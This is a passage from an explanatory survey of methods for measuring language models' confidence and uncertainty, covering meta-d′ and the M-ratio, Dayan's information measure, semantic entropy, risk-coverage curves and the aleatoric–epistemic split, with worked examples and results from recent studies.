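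The type-2 decision is whether the answer is right. The distance between the evidence and the criterion is a sensible basis for this decision. "Written" is a safe answer when $x$ lies far to the right of the criterion, but close to a guess when $x$ barely exceeds it. An ideal observer rates its confidence from this distance without losing any information.

Even an ideal observer's AUROC depends on d′. Errors happen when noise carries the evidence across the criterion to the wrong side. If d′ is small, the two curves overlap so much that errors land almost as far from the criterion as right answers do. If d′ is large, the evidence seldom crosses, and when it does it usually lands just on the other side. The errors then get low confidence, while most right answers lie far from the criterion and get high confidence. For an ideal observer with no preference for either answer and finely graded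 confidence, the figures are:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four observers use all their evidence, yet their AUROC ranges from chance to 0.90. In the top row, every right answer is a lucky guess, so confidence can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

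Meta-d′ amounts to reading that table from right to left. It is the task sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Analysts calculate it in four steps:

1. They compute d′ and the criterion from the answers alone.
2. They count how often each confidence rating accompanies right and wrong answers, separately for the two possible responses.
3. They try out values of meta-d′. For each value they work out which ratings an ideal observer with that sensitivity would give, keeping the criterion in the same relative position, and they choose the value that fits the counts best. The boundaries between one rating and the next can move freely, so that general boldness should not affect the result.
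4. They divide by d′ to get the M-ratio.

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

An observer with a d′ of 3 might give confidence ratings with an AUROC of only 0.80. An ideal observer would reach 0.80 with a d′ of 2, so meta-d′ is about 2 and the M-ratio is about 0.67. Fleming and Lau would say that a third of the evidence was lost between the decision and the rating. An M-ratio of 1 means that no evidence was lost, and values above 1 are possible if the observer learns something after answering, as people do when they notice they pressed the wrong key.

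The M-ratio is appealing because it has a ceiling. How much room for improvement an AUROC of 0.73 leaves, by contrast, depends on how hard the task was.

### Three models on three two-choice tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They saw each sentence in a fresh conversation and gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model saw 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the other two.

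| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
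| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1 by more than the margin of error. The models' ratings tracked correctness but left between a tenth and a third of the available evidence unused.

GPT-5's results best show why researchers in this tradition distrust AUROC as a measure of self-knowledge. Its M-ratio was nearly the same for sentiment and for speech or writing (0.86 and 0.87). Its AUROC was higher for sentiment (0.874 against 0.726) because GPT-5 was better at judging sentiment (its d′ was higher). DeepSeek's M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, although its AUROC ranged from 0.565 to 0.805. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9. But efficiency can vary between tasks. Mistral's M-ratio was clearly higher for sentiment than for the other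 two tasks.

AUROC and the M-ratio can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek's confidence in the sentiment task had a higher AUROC than Mistral's in the speech-or-writing task (0.805 against 0.668) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences were statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the disagreement, but the two results come from different tasks as well as different models. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. In the sentiment task, Mistral had a higher M-ratio than GPT-5 and a lower AUROC, but the difference in M-ratio was not significant and the difference in AUROC was negligible.

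Servajean and Servajean attribute the reversal to Mistral's lower d′, which is probably only part of the explanation. With finely graded confidence, ideal observers with the two fitted values of meta-d′ would have AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.77, a gap of 0.06 compared with the observed 0.14. Much of the rest probably comes from how Mistral used the scale. Outside the sentiment task it gave essentially two of the five ratings, so many right and wrong answers tied. Ties lower AUROC, while meta-d′ largely ignores them. Ignoring them is reasonable when studying how much evidence reaches the ratings, but they matter to someone who wants to know which answers to check. In the missing-"the" task, Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 compares reasonably well with DeepSeek's, but with an AUROC of 0.546 its confidence was almost no help in finding the errors.

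The models also ran with different reasoning settings. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, at its default medium setting, and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, so the differences between them may come from the settings as much as from the models.

In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean tested control by adding a warning to the prompt that one of the two answers would be very risky if wrong. They then measured how far the model's criterion moved. An observer who heeds the warning should give the risky answer only on strong evidence. GPT-5's criterion shifted accordingly in every task. In the speech-or-writing task it moved from −0.13 without a warning to −1.21 with a warning about one answer and 1.00 with a warning about the other, in units of the standard deviation of the evidence. The criteria of DeepSeek and Mistral usually moved in the right direction too, but often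 by much less, and in two comparisons the shift was not significant. A model could also give the risky answer less often by switching some answers at random, but that would lower its d′. In most comparisons d′ hardly changed. The largest exception was GPT-5 in the missing-"the" task, where d′ differed by about 40% between conditions.

### Measuring efficiency on existing benchmarks

Most benchmarks for language models offer four or five options per question. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each question into several two-choice questions, pairing the correct option with each wrong one and presenting every pair in both orders. Its method, called DMC, then fits a measure closely related to meta-d′, with the added constraint that accuracy must rise with confidence, and divides it by d′.

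Wang, Wu and colleagues applied it to LLaMA2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight datasets, from school mathematics to medicine. Averaged over three methods of obtaining confidence, the efficiency scores were 0.32, 0.48 and 0.55, so the more capable models also used more of the evidence. The method made at least as much difference as the model. GPT-4 scored 0.36 when it stated its confidence and 0.72 when they measured confidence by the agreement among its repeated answers. An efficiency score therefore describes a model and a method together. Combinations with higher scores also tended to do better on a separate test of when to decline to answer.

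Their main evidence that DMC separates monitoring from skill is that it barely changes from one dataset to another. GPT-3.5's DMC score for stated confidence stayed between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight, whereas its AUROC, ECE and Brier score varied a great deal. Stability alone is weak evidence, because a measure that ignored the data would be perfectly stable. Chance alone should also have spread the scores more widely than 0.01, since two of the eight datasets contain only about 100 questions each before splitting. Servajean and Servajean had 10,000 sentences per model in the speech-or-writing task and still had margins of error of about 0.06. Perhaps the fitting procedure, or the typical pattern of ratings under each method, determines much of the result.

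### How independent is the M-ratio?

Psychologists have tested more directly whether the M-ratio is independent of task performance, by giving the same people easier and harder versions of a task. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures this way, using three existing datasets with a total of 970 participants. AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations from the hardest version to the easiest, a very large effect. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, fell by an average of 0.18, and it fell in all three datasets. Dividing by d′ therefore removes most of the dependence on task performance but overcorrects slightly. Subtracting d′ instead overcorrects more, with a fall of 0.58.

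Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had already found that the M-ratio correlates with d′ across people, so a small difference in M-ratio between two models of unequal skill could be an artifact of the measure. Rahnev's result does not explain Mistral's pattern, because Mistral had its highest M-ratio in the task it was best at, and the overcorrection would make the M-ratio lower there.

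Rahnev also found that the M-ratio rises somewhat when people give higher ratings in general, even though the fit leaves the boundaries free. This matters for language models, which often give very high ratings. The M-ratio is also not a very stable trait in people. Even with 400 trials a day, the agreement between one day's M-ratio and another's was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of the 17 measures had every property that Rahnev wanted.

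### Comparing models with people

The measures come from psychology, so researchers can apply them to both people and models. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews such comparisons. In one of its examples, GPT-3.5's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.778, although they were too high overall.

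They see several similarities between people and models. Both tend to be overconfident, both improve with training, and both may arrive at confidence in a similar way. The psychologist Asher Koriat theorizes that people feel sure of an answer when the candidate answers that come to mind agree, which resembles measuring a model's confidence by how consistent its answers are.

Steyvers and Peters also point out that many theories of human metacognition involve a second-order representation, which is a separate assessment of the mental state that produced the answer. They add that language models may not form one unless someone prompts them to evaluate themselves. High sensitivity does not establish that a model has one, because the model could also achieve that sensitivity by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. Servajean and Servajean avoid the issue by claiming only that the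 ratings predict correctness.

In the most direct comparison, the psychologists Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked both how confident they were. According to Steyvers and Peters, both groups were overconfident, and their ratings were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that the models, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence afterwards to reflect how they had done. On some tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, models' confidence ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones better than people's.

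However, the samples in this research are small, and Liu and colleagues note that such experiments often use fewer than 50 items. With 30 right and 20 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way, so people and models described as "about equally good" could still differ considerably. Equal sensitivity also means equal efficiency only if the people and the models were equally good at the task.

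### Open-ended questions and Dayan's measure

The most serious objection to the M-ratio is that it does not fit how people mostly use language models. Calculating d′ requires questions with two possible answers, so that there are hits and false alarms to count, but a question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has one right answer and any number of wrong ones. Liu and colleagues list this as one of the approach's limits, and Rahnev used only two-choice data because most of the 17 measures apply only to such data.

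The ideal observer of a two-choice task is the wrong standard for open-ended questions, as model B from the first section shows. If we pretend that its questions had two options and that it favoured neither, its 80% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.68. Its M-ratio is then about 1.8, so its confidence is better than that of an ideal observer with this d′, but this does not mean that it has remarkable insight. Only 40% of its 25 low-confidence answers were right. On a two-choice question, an observer whose answers were right 40% of the time would do better to switch to the other option. An open-ended question has no single other option to switch to, and an answer can easily be more likely wrong than right.

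Some researchers instead treat correctness as the thing to detect, with right and wrong answers in place of written and spoken sentences. This also fails, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is always close to 1. The remaining variation reflects the shapes of the two bell curves. An earlier version of the paper reported such M-ratios for four open models, but Cacioli replaced them after finding that they had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of those shapes.

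The replacement comes from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, who drops the ideal observer and measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If a fraction $a$ of the answers are right, this uncertainty is the entropy

$$h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a),$$

which is 1 bit when half the answers are right and zero when all or none are. Now sort the answers by confidence. Group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of them, of which a fraction $a_k$ are right. The information that confidence carries about correctness is the overall uncertainty minus the average uncertainty left within the groups, and dividing by the overall uncertainty gives a score from 0 to 1:

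$$\frac{h(a) - \sum_k w_k\, h(a_k)}{h(a)}$$

Model B's overall uncertainty is $h(0.80) = 0.722$ bits. It is right on 93.3% of its 75 high-confidence answers and 40% of its 25 low-confidence ones, so what remains is

$$0.75 \times h(0.933) + 0.25 \times h(0.40) = 0.75 \times 0.353 + 0.25 \times 0.971 = 0.508 \text{ bits.}$$

Confidence removes 0.214 of the 0.722 bits of uncertainty, or about 30%. Model A has only one group, whose accuracy equals the overall accuracy, so its confidence removes no uncertainty and the model scores zero.

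The formula needs no d′, bell curves or particular number of options. A model that can reliably tell its 80% answers from its 90% answers scores higher than one that lumps them together, whereas the M-ratio does not directly reward this. Like resolution, the measure ignores the order of the confidences, so a model that was sure of all its wrong answers and none of its right ones would get a perfect score. The measure also comes out too high in small samples. If every answer had its own confidence value, each group would hold one answer, no uncertainty would remain within groups, and even random confidence would score 1. Cacioli therefore uses a few broad groups, shuffles the confidences many times to see what score arises by chance, and subtracts that chance score.

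The larger drawback is that this score, unlike the M-ratio, does not separate monitoring from skill. By Dayan's figures, an ideal observer scores only about 0.06 with a d′ of 1, because the evidence is too poor for confidence to reveal much about correctness, and about 0.19 with a d′ of 2. The M-ratio is 1 in both cases. Dayan offers another version that divides by the ideal observer's information instead, but it again depends on d′ and therefore on the two-choice task. So on open-ended questions, a higher score may still mean that the model has better evidence, which is the ambiguity Nelson wanted to remove.

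## The uncertainty tradition: how unsure is the model, and about what?

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, the model will give that answer almost every time, but if the probability is spread over many, the result depends on chance. Researchers in the uncertainty tradition measure this spread. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictive state and distinguish it from confidence, which concerns whether a prediction is correct.

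The spread in a model's answers exists whether or not anyone asks the model how sure it is. A stated confidence is itself generated text, and training can distort it like any other text. Researchers can estimate the spread by running the model several times. They don't need examples of right and wrong answers, so they can use the same method on a subject nobody has tested before. The spread can also have different causes, which a single confidence score doesn't distinguish. A model that lacks a fact could look it up, but if the question is vague, the model should ask what the user meant.

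### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The usual way of dividing uncertainty by its cause comes from risk analysis. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the thing being predicted, and no amount of learning removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives two medical questions as examples. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin, so a model whose answers vary must lack some knowledge. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several good answers, and a model that has learned them all could reasonably give a different one each time.

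To separate the two, researchers traditionally compare several plausible versions of a model, for example copies trained from different random starting points. They measure spread by entropy, the same quantity as in Dayan's measure but taken over all the possible answers instead of over right and wrong. If a model gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$, its predictive entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

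The total uncertainty is the entropy of the versions' average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\text{average prediction})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of the versions' entropies}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement between versions}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose two versions of a model answer a yes-or-no question. If both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, each has an entropy of 1 bit and they don't disagree, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. But each version's entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

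Training many versions of a large language model is too expensive for most purposes, so most methods measure how much a single model's answers vary without identifying why they vary.

### Entropy over meanings

Predictive entropy is easy to compute on a multiple-choice question. In free text, an entropy over wordings counts each phrasing of the same answer as a separate answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning first. The simplest version has four steps:

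1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other, which a second language model or a smaller program trained for the purpose can judge.
3. Put answers with the same meaning into one group, and compute each group's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy of those shares.

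Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

| Wording | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "The capital is Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |

The five wordings have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and their entropy is 2.05 bits. The two meanings have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

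$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 \text{ bits.}$$

If the ten answers had named five different cities in the same proportions, the entropy over wordings would still be 2.05 bits, and so would the semantic entropy. Only semantic entropy distinguishes a model that varies its phrasing from one that varies its answer. When token probabilities are available, another version of the method sums the probabilities of the wordings in each group instead of counting answers.

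Entailment has to hold in both directions because a vague answer can follow from a precise one. "Canberra" entails "a city in Australia", but not the reverse, so the two stay in separate groups. This strictness sometimes causes mistakes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

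Semantic entropy describes the question as a whole, so in the example above it is 0.72 bits whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Sydney". Researchers who use it as a confidence signal treat low entropy as high confidence.

### From semantic entropy to error detection

In 2020, Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales studied entropy as a measure of uncertainty in machine translation. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar tested it on question answering and labeled answers as correct or incorrect using ROUGE, which scores an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer.

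A year later, Farquhar and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature*. They were looking for what they call confabulations, fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model could have answered differently with another random seed. One model, for example, sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar-looking wrong one, although the question was identical each time. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. For each question they drew ten answers to compute the entropy. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

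| Confidence signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning raised the AUROC by about 0.10. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for each model family and size. The trained classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions, which supports the argument for a method that needs no labelled examples. However, P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues allowed that it might catch up in very capable models. Their figures also include errors that a model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy can't detect.

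Longer texts need an extra stage, because a model that writes two biographies of the same person may mention family in one and profession in the other without being unsure about either. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the questions to get the claim's uncertainty score. This score separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

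### Selective prediction and risk-coverage curves

Farquhar and colleagues judged semantic entropy by how well it predicted errors, as the tradition does with nearly all its methods. Liang and colleagues explain that because a model's true uncertainty is unknown, researchers compare an uncertainty score with something they can check, usually correctness. Ielanskyi and colleagues list 14 studies, 11 of which used question answering, and describe AUROC as the most common measure. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey the field and find a similar preference. Researchers have evaluated nearly all the methods that compare repeated answers by how well they rank answers, but have mostly measured calibration for methods that estimate a distribution over the model's parameters.

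Ranking matters because engineers use the scores for selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines for reading printed characters, worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing. As with the expert check in the calibration section, the threshold depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied selective prediction to deep neural networks and showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a desired level with high probability.

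Two quantities describe how a selective system performs:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad\qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

Model B from the first section gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers. If it answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 20%. If it gives only the answers with a confidence of 0.95, it answers 75 questions and gets 5 wrong, so its risk falls to 6.7%. It then withholds 15 of its 20 wrong answers, but also 10 of its 80 right ones.

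A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage as answers are added from most to least confident. B's curve is flat at 6.7% up to a coverage of 75%, because B gives those 75 answers the same confidence, and then climbs to 20%. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so it can only abstain at random, and its curve is flat at 20%. With a perfect signal, the risk would stay at zero until all 80 right answers were included.

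Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It is the share of the possible improvement over random abstention that a signal achieves:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{random}} - \text{area}_{\text{signal}}}{\text{area}_{\text{random}} - \text{area}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

where each area lies under a risk-coverage curve. For model B this is (0.200 − 0.085)/(0.200 − 0.021), or about 0.64. Model A scores 0, and a perfect signal scores 1.

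Researchers in the uncertainty tradition therefore routinely measure discrimination, unlike those behind the best-known work on calibration. But they use it as a stand-in for the uncertainty they set out to measure. This should work when a question has one right answer, because a model that spreads its answers must be giving some wrong ones. When a question has several good answers, a model can spread its answers among them without being wrong, so a score can track uncertainty well and still discriminate poorly.

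### Questions with several good answers

Tomov and colleagues worked out mathematically when the spread of a model's answers shows what the model doesn't know. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$, which gives each good answer its proper share:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2 p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

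The epistemic part is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as they diverge.

With only one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the epistemic part is $-\log_2 p(\text{right answer})$. A large spread then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.4, the right one doesn't either, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.32 bits. A small spread means that the model is either right or confidently wrong. A model that does well on average can't be confidently wrong very often, so a small spread usually means low epistemic uncertainty.

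Both arguments fail when a question has several good answers. Suppose a model divides its probability equally among four drugs. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if all four are equally good, because the model has matched the truth, but 2 bits if only one is right. The model's distribution is the same either way, so no formula that uses only this distribution can distinguish the two cases. Tomov and colleagues proved that the problem arises for every distribution, including one concentrated on a single answer.

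To test the theory they needed questions with a known $p^*$. They took two existing sets of questions with several answers and counted how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in the English Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. The new sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. They scored each method by how often it correctly picks which of two questions has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six models, or combinations of them:

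| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several answers (MAQA*) | Several answers (AmbigQA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Many methods did worse than chance on the questions with the most evenly split answers, because a large spread on those questions was a sign that the model knew the alternatives.

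This is strong evidence that the methods do not measure epistemic uncertainty in general. It is weaker evidence about finding errors, because the scores are based on the match with Wikipedia's proportions, not on correctness. A model that says "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" otherwise never gives a wrong answer, and someone who wants the name of one princess has no reason to prefer a model that says "Anna" a third of the time. Yet by the formula above, the first model's epistemic uncertainty is about 1.3 bits, as high as that of a model that assigns a probability of 0.42 to the only right answer to another question.

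A study of correctness itself comes closer to what users need. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and a second institution wrote 539 sets of three related questions with the help of GPT-5, and human annotators checked every question. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The remaining question leaves out something essential. A question about the first club to win three named European football competitions, for instance, becomes one about "all three of those tournaments", with no names given. The researchers tested 16 confidence signals on five models. The AUROCs for semantic entropy are typical:

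| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |

Adding ambiguous questions lowered the AUROC of all 16 signals when averaged over the models, and lowered it in all but one of the 80 combinations of signal and model. The exception was the probability of the whole answer on GPT-4.1, which rose from 0.722 to 0.729.

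The two complications reduce AUROC in opposite ways. When a question has several right answers, the model seems unsure even when it answers correctly. For example, a model that knows ten desert animals and names them equally often gives each a probability of only 0.1. The two smallest drops in the middle column, one of which is actually a slight rise, support this explanation. The researchers suggest that smaller models often know only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it, while larger models know several. When a question is ambiguous, the model settles on one interpretation and repeats it, so it seems confident in answers that are wrong.

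In the last column, the researchers counted any definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even if it matched what the writer had in mind. Only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as right. The drop therefore shows that the signals do not reliably indicate when to ask the user a question, but it does not show that they became worse at finding factual mistakes. The GPT-4.1 figures are also imprecise because the model got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.1 around an AUROC of 0.73. The drop for Llama 3.3 70B on questions with several right answers, from 0.847 to 0.648, is far too large to be due to chance.

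The same experiments complicate the claim that it is better not to ask the model for its confidence. On single-answer questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.921, and no other signal exceeded 0.794. When ambiguous questions were added, its AUROC fell to 0.662 and several other signals did better. In a smaller test on the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the pattern was reversed. A measure of agreement among repeated answers had the highest PRR on single-answer questions, but stated confidence had the highest once ambiguous questions were added (0.577 against 0.445 for the next best signal on GPT-5.4). Some models can apparently recognise an underspecified question even when their answers to it hardly vary.

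### Can knowing the source help?

If ambiguity misleads the signals, giving an error detector an estimate of each question's ambiguity should help. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this on five open models in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained one small network to predict errors from uncertainty scores and another to estimate how likely a question was to be ambiguous, then combined the two. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" illustrates the intended effect. The answer can be 256, the number of levels in the game, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The model's answer was acceptable, but the detector put the chance of an error at 73.8% when it used semantic entropy alone. Adding the ambiguity estimate lowered that to nearly zero.

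For Qwen3-14B, adding the ambiguity estimate raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, where over half the questions are ambiguous, and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. But ambiguity may not be the main reason for the gain. The estimates were not very good at identifying ambiguous questions, with AUROCs of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the actual labels instead of the estimates, PRR rose less, to 0.471 and 0.673. They suggest that a graded estimate contains more information than a yes-or-no label. Another possibility is that the second network also detects signs of difficulty that have little to do with ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their networks' settings using the same questions they report results for, which tends to inflate the scores.

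Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tried to measure each source separately. They computed semantic entropy three times for each question, and varied something different each time. For input ambiguity they asked five paraphrases of the question. For knowledge gaps they asked five copies of the model, each fine-tuned slightly differently. For randomness in the choice of tokens they asked the same model the same question five times. On trivia questions, the AUROCs for predicting errors were:

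| Source varied | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 0.705 | 0.761 |
| Copy of the model | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| Choice of tokens | 0.731 | 0.636 |

The middle row is surprising, since lack of knowledge ought to cause many errors on trivia. The most likely explanation is that five copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge and so give the same wrong answers. The label on the top row is also questionable. A faithful paraphrase of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous, so this test measures how easily a change of wording changes the model's answer, which can happen even when the question is clear. On school mathematics problems, most of the scores were close to chance, and two of Gemma's were well below it. The three scores can help locate what makes a model's answers unstable, but their names suggest that they measure more than they do.

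### The case for rethinking the split

The sources of uncertainty may be hard to measure partly because of the concepts themselves. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too limited for language-model agents, which hold conversations and can look things up. They begin with contradictions between definitions. For example, there may be only two plausible versions of a model left, one certain of "yes" and the other of "no". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many plausible models remain. A third definition measures it by how much similar training data the model has seen, which the example doesn't specify.

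Theorists also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data will never remove the resulting errors, so some theorists call them irreducible and therefore aleatoric. Others point out that a curved model would remove them. Language model researchers disagree in a similar way about semantic entropy. Ielanskyi and colleagues class the uncertainty it measures in a single model as mostly aleatoric, while Tomov and colleagues test it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

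Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues estimated both kinds of uncertainty with a wide range of methods. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they put the cases in a very similar order. They also performed about equally well on tasks meant for only one of them, such as recognising unfamiliar inputs. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the two estimates separately. The distinction could still be meaningful, because the estimates may be poor measures of two different things, and Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the traditional approach remains useful in some areas.

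Their argument about agents doesn't depend on those estimates. When a user asks "When was that building constructed?", a system that can only answer can't reduce its uncertainty about which building the user means, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. It becomes reducible if the system can ask "Which building?" Reducible uncertainty can also become irreducible, as when an agent searches for a fact it lacks and finds only conflicting sources. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric therefore depends on what the agent can do next, and this can change during a conversation.

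Kirchhof and colleagues instead propose three directions for research. The first is to study uncertainty that arises because the user has left out information or has not yet made the task clear. The second is for agents to learn to ask follow-up questions that reduce this uncertainty. The third is for agents to explain in words what they are still unsure about and which possibilities remain open, because a number alone leaves this out. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that agents tend to be overconfident, so when a method uses uncertainty to decide whether to ask or act, the signal that should prompt a question may never appear.

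The five main models in *Why Don't You Know?* rarely asked for clarification. On 539 ambiguous questions, Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification or declined to answer 19 times, Qwen 2.5 14B did so 4 times, and the other three never did. But the prompt told them to reply in one sentence with only the answer, so these counts are weak evidence of what the models would do if they were free to ask.

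## One quantity under several names: how the traditions overlap and diverge

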